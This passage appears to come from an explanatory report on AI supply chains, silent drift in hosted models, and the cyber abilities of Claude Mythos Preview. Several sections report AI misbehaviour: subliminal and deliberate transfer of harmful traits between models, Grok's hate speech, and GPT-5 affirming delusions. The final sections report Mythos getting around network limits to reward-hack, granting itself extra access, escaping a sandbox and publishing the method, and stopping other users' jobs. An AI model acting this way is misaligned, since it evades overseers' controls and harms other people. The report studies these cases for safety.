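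If every generation had an independent 15% chance of changing the licence, a model three generations from its base would have a 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39% chance of at least one change. The true figure may well be lower, because developers have less reason to change a licence that is already permissive. A permissive label doesn't necessarily cancel the original terms, so a company that relies on the label could break a condition it has never seen.

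Documentation also gets shorter when one model is built from another. On Hugging Face, a model's documentation is its model card, a page that describes its uses, limits and risks. The parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. A short card can be adequate if it links to a good one, but someone who reads only the child's card may miss a warning about the parent.

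The list of supported languages also tends to shrink after fine-tuning, usually towards English. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's abilities in the other languages, or the developer may just not have tested or listed them. In either case, the Danish furniture shop would have reason to run its own tests, because the parent model's list doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuned model works well in Danish.

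Laufer and colleagues found that two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If developers' changes were random, the siblings should drift apart. The pattern suggests that developers are making similar changes without coordinating, perhaps because they use the same tools and serve the same market. Thousands of people each shortening a page or picking a convenient licence is another example of the tyranny of small decisions.

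*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that, among models people download from Hugging Face, licences with rules on acceptable use have been replacing fully open ones. This and Laufer and colleagues' finding on licences can both hold, because the 2025 study counts downloads while Laufer and colleagues count links between parent and child models. Popular base models can adopt more restrictions while their derivatives drop them. The 2025 study also reports that about 7% of downloads went to models with at least two rounds of derivation, so long chains exist but most users are close to a base model.

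All of these studies depend on what uploaders write about their models, which is often wrong or missing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a supply-chain study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had some critical information missing or incorrect. It also cites a study of 159,000 models in which uploaders disclosed the training data for only 14%, reported on bias for 18% and specified a licence for 32%. Some of the licence changes in the family trees may therefore be clerical errors, but these can still mislead people who rely on the stated licence.

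A builder can follow the labels back to the base model and read its licence and model card, which takes a few minutes if the labels are correct. If the labels lead to a model with no listed parent and no description of its data, the builder can at least test the model for the intended use or choose a different one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data can reveal many inherited faults, but an experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that it can miss some completely. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they gave the language model GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt that told it to love owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers, discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this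 training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

They repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data, the students gave harmful answers to open questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

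The controls rule out several simpler explanations. Students trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt didn't come to prefer owls, so training on numbers wasn't enough by itself. In the second experiment, students of ordinary teachers gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time. When Cloud and colleagues put the owl teacher's numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it didn't pick up the preference. Language models asked to inspect the data couldn't reliably detect the trait either, so the numbers didn't contain a coded message that another reader could work out.

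The effect also mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 didn't pick up the preference from numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano. The effect did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but they had started from the same initial parameters, the values that training adjusts.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters θ, and that training has moved the teacher a small distance d, to θ + d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this brings it closer to the teacher, one multiplies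 the student's movement by the teacher's:

d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input was. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pick up its other traits too. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the difference between their outputs no longer comes from d alone, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this result for small steps. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

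In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the subliminal learning effect to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed the effect. But in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Andrew Draganov and colleagues turned the method into a deliberate attack that worked across different models and still worked after another model paraphrased every example. They used ordinary text instead of numbers, so what the text emphasised may have conveyed some of the preference, and any model can learn from that.

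These experiments used teachers with one strong, artificial trait, and nobody knows how often something similar happens by accident in commercial training. But the conditions for it are common, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones from the same family. A developer who buys synthetic data can ask which model produced it and whether that model shares a base with the one they plan to train. If it does, filtering the data isn't enough, and the developer also needs to test the finished student for traits they wouldn't expect from the data.

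### What a map of suppliers can show

The organisations behind datasets and models also depend on one another. Cen and colleagues mapped about 9,700 actors using more than 13,000 documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract from each document who supplied, funded or worked with whom. To study the map's structure, they dropped rarely mentioned actors, which left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

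The resulting network is highly concentrated. The most connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of the relationships. Chips and computing power are the most concentrated part, followed by models. Model relationships are as concentrated as if about 28 equally connected companies held all of them, although the map contains 1,204 companies. Data is more evenly spread, but a single supplier can still reach several competitors. The map lists Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data, as a supplier to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If its instructions to labellers contained a mistake, all four companies could inherit it at the same time without copying from each other.

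Concentration rose between 2022 and 2026 even as more companies joined the network. But some of the measured concentration probably comes from starting the search with large model developers, which were bound to appear near the centre. Cen and colleagues searched in English from a San Francisco location, and about 80% of the monthly relationships appear in only one document. They count relationships rather than money, and they think revenue-based market shares would look even more concentrated. When they checked 50 randomly chosen entries, they confirmed 45 in full. One had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

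A builder can use the map to look up a supplier's own suppliers and ask about them before signing a contract. Without it, most companies know little about anyone beyond their direct partners, a limit that Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". A missing link doesn't prove that two companies are unconnected, because the map leaves out private deals, and the furniture shop in Denmark wouldn't appear on it either.

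### How improvements and fixes spread

The same links that pass on faults also pass on improvements. A small firm that fine-tunes a base model gets abilities it could never have afforded to train itself. PyTorch's safer default for loading files reached programs whose developers had never thought about the danger. The Therac-20 inherited its interlocks from older machines that worked without a computer, and those interlocks protected patients from a bug nobody knew about. News of the bug also passed along these links, informally from Therac-25 users to Therac-20 users. Borger found the connection, and the US Food and Drug Administration then warned the other owners.

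Fixes often take more work to spread than the original fault did, because somebody must apply them to every copy. Stability AI says it used filtered data for later versions of Stable Diffusion, which helped people who adopted those versions but did not change the hundreds of derivatives of version 1.5. If IBM corrected the base model in the family tree above, the fine-tuned and compressed models descended from it would keep the old parameters until their developers rebuilt them, and some of those developers have probably stopped maintaining them. *When Models Meet Users* cites research that found upkeep on Hugging Face to be mainly "perfective", meaning that developers refine models that already work rather than correct faults.

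A builder who downloads a model can reduce this problem by recording the exact version, subscribing to the supplier's notices and keeping the data needed to repeat the fine-tuning. A company that rents a hosted model gets corrections without doing any of this, because the supplier replaces the model on its own servers. The company also gets any other changes the supplier has made.

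## How can a system become riskier when its operator has changed nothing?

The furniture shop's staff had changed nothing, so they had no reason to retest their assistant before it leaked a customer's address. The dependency drift in that case came from a supplier's update, but drift has other sources. The world around a system can change while its components stay the same, and a system's output can change its later input.

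### Components, surroundings and feedback

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted models, unlike ordinary software libraries, can change without the developer installing a new version. The provider can replace the model, its safety rules or the software that runs it while customers keep using the same address. After such a change, a customer's product may make more mistakes, refuse requests it used to accept, or return answers in a format that the next program can't read.

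Monitoring rarely catches such changes, because most of it tracks crashes and slow responses, and a model that has drifted still answers promptly and fluently. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. It does so for months, but after an unannounced update it sometimes fails to. Customers grow less satisfied, and the operator takes weeks to notice the pattern. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that operators take between a day and several weeks to detect this kind of drift.

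An unchanged system can also become riskier because the world around it changes. Suppose the shop has a filter that catches 90% of fraudulent refund claims. In a normal month, 1% of its 10,000 claims are fraudulent, so the shop pays out on 10 of them. Then a trick for getting refunds spreads on social media, and the share of fraudulent claims rises to 5%. The filter still catches 90%, but the shop now pays out on 50. A test on last year's claims would still show a 90% catch rate. Supabase's old default became riskier in the same way when AI tools began to create tables.

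Feedback is harder to spot, because the cause may be in a system that the operator has never heard of.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience running such systems at Google to describe a principle called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others. If one input changes, the best weights for the rest may change too, so an engineer can't alter one part and count on the others to work as before. The principle also applies to changes in training settings, thresholds and the choice of data.

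Even correcting an error can do damage. Say a courier's delivery estimates are always two days too short, and a shop's model has learned to add two days before promising a date. If the courier fixes its estimates without telling the shop, the shop will start promising dates that are two days too late. The courier's engineers couldn't have known that anyone had adapted to the error.

Two models can also influence each other through the people who use them. Sculley and colleagues mention a web page on which one model picks the products and another picks the reviews. Some invented numbers show what can happen. A seller uses fake reviews to get 100 extra clicks on a badly made sofa. For every extra click that the product model brings in, the review model reacts by showing the sofa's reviews more prominently, which brings in another 0.8 clicks. For each of those, the product model moves the sofa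 up the page and brings in another 0.5. The clicks arrive in the sequence 100, 80, 40, 32, 16 and so on, where each pair is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the pair before it. The total is

(100 + 80) / (1 − 0.4) = 300.

Now the team in charge of reviews improves its model, so that it responds with 1.4 clicks instead of 0.8. Each pair is then 0.7 times the last, and the total becomes

(100 + 140) / (1 − 0.7) = 800.

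The product team has changed nothing, yet the same fraud now works almost three times as well. If the reviews model responded with 2 clicks, each pair would be as large as the last, and the total would keep growing until the shop ran out of customers. Neither team could find this by testing its own model alone. The two models can also belong to different companies. In the paper's other example, two rival investment firms each run a stock-market model, and a bug in one model changes the prices that the other reacts to.

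Taken literally, the principle is an exaggeration, since most changes to most systems do little. The paper draws on engineers' experience and doesn't count how often a small change caused a large effect. Its practical point is that an engineer can't tell in advance which changes are harmless.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known measurement of drift in a hosted model, though the models they tested are now long out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

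Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but the test may have picked up a change in habit rather than ability. The June version skipped the reasoning steps and just gave an answer, so the average response shrank from 638 characters to about four. It called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), and because half the numbers on the list were composite, it scored about 50%. It would have scored nearly 100% on a list of only composite numbers and about 2% on a list of only primes. The March version scored only 59.6% without the instruction to think step by step, so it wasn't much good at recognising primes at a glance either.

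The objection is right about what the test measured, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the missing steps. An operator may be able to restore those steps by rewording the prompt, but that doesn't help an operator who doesn't know that anything has happened. A product that relied on the old prompt would have lost 33 percentage points of accuracy whatever the cause.

Chance doesn't explain the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version twice, its answers differed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed in a second arithmetic test. However, the March and June models were dated versions that OpenAI offered separately. Chen and colleagues' study shows how much can change from one version to the next, but not that a provider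 altered a version after freezing it.

### Hourly checks on 189 models

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities.

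These numbers wobble even when nobody has changed anything, partly because a provider's servers process many customers' requests together. The method therefore compares averages. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i over 24 hourly checks, b̄ᵢ is its average over the next 24, and n tokens appear in all, then the size of the shift is

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

They reported a change only if S was large and also stood at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

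They found 37 suspected unannounced changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their parameters. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it regularly makes changes.

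The method can't show what changed or whether the model got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the model splits text into tokens. But an operator can use the method to decide when to run a fuller test, and an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the numbers the method requires.

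A change can also be large enough to reverse the result of a safety test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. In August 2025, a benchmark had found that the chat version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true instead of pushing back, as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint on the same 14 opening prompts in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

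This change was an improvement, and the endpoint's name ended in "latest", so developers should have expected updates. Fourteen conversations are also a small sample. Still, a regulator who relied on the August result in October would have misjudged the product. If the change had made the product worse, a regulator who relied on an earlier good result would have missed a serious danger.

### Grok, July 2025

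Users of the social network X can call Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into a conversation by typing its name. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI (2025) blamed on old code.

xAI says it updated software upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the update added a set of discarded instructions to what the bot received. xAI noticed offensive replies the next morning and began to investigate. At 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, it switched the bot off on X.

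Engineers removed instructions to find which ones had caused the behavior. They singled out three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post, and to be engaging and reply like a human. Together these led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. A thread can contain Grok's own earlier replies, so one extreme answer could have made the next more likely.

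Sculley and colleagues warned about obsolete code left in working systems. Their example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of such code.

xAI could have noticed sooner. Comparing the full text that the bot received before and after the update would have revealed the extra instructions before any user saw a reply. The company says that it tests the bot before releasing changes, but it doesn't explain why those tests failed to catch this one. Automatic monitoring could also have helped overnight. According to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which appears on the website of US senator John Hickenlooper, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A program that counts repeated phrases would have caught that.

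A rival explanation is that xAI changed Grok's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* dates the new text to 6 July, two days before the worst posts, and connects it with Musk's complaint in June that Grok was repeating "legacy media".

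The two explanations are compatible. If removing the old lines stopped the behaviour, they were necessary, but they may have had this effect only in combination with the new line. The difference matters for whether anyone made a decision, because nobody seems to have chosen to bring back the discarded instructions, whereas somebody chose the new one publicly and for a stated purpose. Only xAI's own account supports the accidental version, and the company had an obvious interest in that version. xAI was also both supplier and operator here, so this was drift for the bot and its users, but no other company imposed it on xAI.

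### Claude, August and September 2025

In April 2024, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had got worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment quoted by Willison (2024). Sixteen months later, faults in the systems around the file did make Claude worse for some users, though the file itself had stayed the same.

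Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The dates below come from the postmortem and the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Fault | Dates | Claude models affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong type of server | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted some of the text | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
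| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | 26 August to 5 September | Haiku 3.5, some Sonnet 4; later also found in Opus 3 |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one request go to the wrong server in that period.

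An earlier workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic worked around a fault in how Claude picked its next token on one type of chip. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug in the compiler. The Therac-20's interlocks had hidden a bug in the same way.

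Users noticed first, and some reported problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It began to investigate in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and by 12 September it had identified all three causes. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to any one fault. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

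A calculation helps explain why the company's regular tests missed the problem. Suppose Anthropic had asked Sonnet 4 1,000 questions every day, and it normally got 90% right. If every misrouted answer had been wrong, the first bug would initially have lowered the score by 0.9 × 0.8% ≈ 0.7 percentage points. But the score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 points, so nobody could have seen the drop in one day's results. At the 16% peak, the drop would have been over 14 points, which would have been obvious. But if misrouting had spoiled only one in ten of the answers that would otherwise have been right, the drop would have been 1.4 points even at the peak. Averaging daily results over a month would reveal changes this small, but with a month's delay.

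Better tests could have caught some of it earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check a small piece of code whenever someone changes it. He was judging from the code Anthropic published, which may not represent everything it runs. His criticism is strongest for the compiler bug, because Anthropic had known since December that this part of the system was fragile, and a direct test of token choice avoids the noise of a general exam. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and more testing on the systems customers use.

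Seven months later, Claude Code had another set of overlapping faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Again, internal tests didn't reproduce the problem at first, and users' detailed reports led engineers to the causes.

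The three changes differ in whether anyone decided to take the risk. When Anthropic lowered the default, it weighed quality against speed and told users about the change. It later called this the wrong trade-off. Most users kept the lower setting even after the company added notices about how to change it. Nobody chose the forgetting bug, which got past human and automated reviews. The short-answers instruction falls between these two cases. The company tested it for weeks and saw no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

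### Version pinning and what it costs

An operator can avoid many surprises by pinning a version, which means using one fixed version of a component until someone has tested a newer one. Sculley and colleagues recommended this for data from other teams. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies treat hosted models the same way and adopt an update only after it passes their own tests.

Pinning also keeps out improvements. By June 2023, GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions, which may annoy some users but prevents some harmful uses. A company that stayed on the March version didn't get this change. If a developer could have frozen the chat version of GPT-5 in August 2025, the frozen version would have kept encouraging delusions after OpenAI's endpoint improved. A program that pins an old version of PyTorch keeps that version's unsafe default. The operator has to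 weigh the chance that an update will break something against the known faults of the current version.

Pinning a model also doesn't prevent every change. Claude's model file stayed the same throughout August 2025, and the Claude Code faults of 2026 were in the product around the model and didn't affect customers who called the model directly. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in open-weight models, which suggests that a model's behaviour can change under the same name when someone else runs the servers. A company can pin a model more fully by running an open-weight one on its own machines, but then it has to find and install every security fix itself. Neither kind of pinning would protect the furniture shop from a new refund trick.

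Finally, providers withdraw old versions. *AI Assurance* notes that providers announce withdrawals, unlike quiet updates, so the operator has a date to work to. But moving to a newer version can bring several years' changes at once. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer complains that Google's Gemini 3.6 ignores the settings that control how varied its answers are, and rejects requests in which the developer has written the start of the answer. Products that depend on either feature need new code before they can move. This is one customer's complaint, and the developer accepts that Google may have had good safety reasons. A team that rewrites its prompts while changing the model can't tell which change caused a new fault, so *AI Assurance* advises testing each change separately before testing them together.

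Teams usually design these tests to check that the new version can still do the old version's work. The furniture shop's assistant would probably have passed, because the newer model was at least as good at answering questions about refunds. But a test about refunds wouldn't have revealed that the newer model could also write database queries.

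## Do dangerous abilities appear that nobody set out to build?

In the furniture shop example, the newer model could write database queries although nobody had trained it for that specifically. Real developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after building it. They scale models up, which means training larger ones on more data with more computing power, because this makes models better at many tasks at once. They don't choose each ability that results.

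Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear without warning or grow gradually. A developer can't weigh the risk of a particular ability before training if it appears without warning. If abilities grow gradually, a developer who is surprised by one may have measured the wrong thing.

### Sudden abilities or harsh scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. In one, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

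A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

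A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds about 11 points to the final score. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49 points, although the increase is only half as large. A developer who tests the 50% model on 100 questions has about a 91% chance of seeing no correct answers, and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

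A developer who watches only the final score can still be surprised by an ability that improves smoothly. Partial credit helps, but the developer has to know which steps deserve it. That is easy with the digits of a sum and much harder with breaking into a computer network, where nobody has a complete list of the steps in advance. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right way to judge danger, because an attack that fails at the last step usually doesn't get the attacker what he wanted. Wei and colleagues had acknowledged that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. The two papers disagree less about the curves than about whether to call the jump real, and someone defending a network has to deal with the jump in successful attacks either way.

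### How well can anyone forecast an ability?

Developers can forecast some results well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. Other abilities remained hard to predict, according to the report. On a test of judging whether a past bet had been wise, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

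In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Averaging over many tests of related skills removes some of this irregularity. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one score, and from early 2025 the best models' scores rose along a roughly straight line. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026 about seven months ahead of that line, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone who extended the line would have correctly predicted that models would reach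 Mythos Preview's level, but not until around November 2026. Defenders who relied on that forecast would have had about seven months less to prepare than they expected.

Anthropic's own index of general ability also began rising faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, estimates the recent rate of improvement at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the period is divided. The company attributes the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. It also warns that few of its tests were hard enough to measure the new model's ability precisely. Forecasters need hard enough tests before such a model exists, but nobody can check whether the tests work without one.

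### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, largely because of the model's hacking skills.

To attack a program, someone usually has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to attack software overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

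The 181 successes included repeats of the same attacks. In the version of the test that the system card describes, almost every successful run used the same two flaws, and the setup left out some of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

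These results look sudden or gradual depending on whether one counts completed attacks or steps, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. The best result rose from no completed attacks to three in ten attempts, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times in ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That would require about 98.4% per step under the same assumptions, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. The real steps differ in difficulty and models get stuck on particular ones, so the calculation shows only how sensitive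 the final score is to small changes in the success rate per step.

Harsh scoring doesn't account for all of the jump. Carlini and colleagues also used a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program, to grade attacks on about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview reached the lowest two levels 595 times, while each of the two earlier models did so about 250 to 275 times. It reached the top level on ten targets, which neither earlier model did on any.

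AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a program whose code had already been through several AI checkers, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Part of the ability may therefore have existed for some time before anyone paid to use it on this scale. A better scoring rule wouldn't have revealed the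 ability sooner, because someone had to look for it.

### Where did the hacking skill come from?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to fix it already knows much of what an attacker needs.

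There are good reasons to suspect targeted training instead. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. A program can check whether an attack worked, and free software supplies almost unlimited practice targets. Anthropic had also built hacking tests for its safety work, which it could easily have turned into training tasks. And Mythos Preview improved more at hacking and programming than at most other things, as one would expect after focused practice. If this is right, somebody did decide to build the ability, and other companies could probably produce something similar with smaller models. But this argument is based on how training usually works, without inside knowledge of how Anthropic trained this model.

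A third possibility is that training rewarded a kind of hacking that nobody had set as a task. The system card contains evidence for this, although Anthropic doesn't offer it as an explanation. During training the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through its task, which training rewarded whenever the shortcut earned a higher score. The model succeeded in downloading data in about 0.01% of training episodes, and in about 0.2% it gave itself more access than it was meant to have. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of episodes, but if there were 100 million, there would have been about 10,000 successful downloads and 200,000 cases of extra access. However, the model may have kept repeating a few simple tricks, which would make it more likely to hack but not much better at it.

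Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 comes close to a test of these explanations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets on which the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
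| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and built about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. So general improvement can produce a lot of hacking skill, much as Carlini and colleagues claimed. But Opus 5 still built far fewer exploits than Mythos 5, although the two were comparable on many tests of general ability. This suggests that something more specific than general ability explains the gap, and targeted training is an obvious candidate. The difference is less clear in AISI's results, where an early version of Opus 5 did about as well as both Mythos models on simulated networks.

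The comparison is an imperfect test. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for what it left out, and there is no sharp line between a hacking task and a hard programming task. Opus 5's training data also included text from other models, which Anthropic doesn't name. If one of them was a Mythos model, Opus 5 could have learned part of the skill from its text.

By Anthropic's account, it decided to build a more capable model without anyone deciding to make it good at hacking. But the company had been testing its models for hacking skill and knew that the skill was growing, so training a stronger model was a decision about this kind of risk, even though nobody decided how large the jump in skill would be. Anthropic could have held back, but GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, so another company would probably have reached the same level within months.

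Once Anthropic had measured the ability, it had to decide what to do about it. It restricted Mythos Preview, and when it released its next model, Opus 4.7, it said it had tried to reduce that model's hacking skills during training. Opus 5 became better at hacking even without such training, and Anthropic released it with filters that block requests to build exploits. Some developers also commit in advance to particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability.

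### What Anthropic knew when its staff began using the model

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Results during training had suggested the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company kept a new model out of its internal programming tools for 24 hours while a team checked whether it might damage Anthropic's systems. The team ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

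Anthropic later wrote of these early versions, "We were not aware of the level of risk", referring to reckless behaviour by the model itself rather than misuse by outsiders. Staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one job on a server, and it stopped every similar job, including other people's, despite a warning to be careful.

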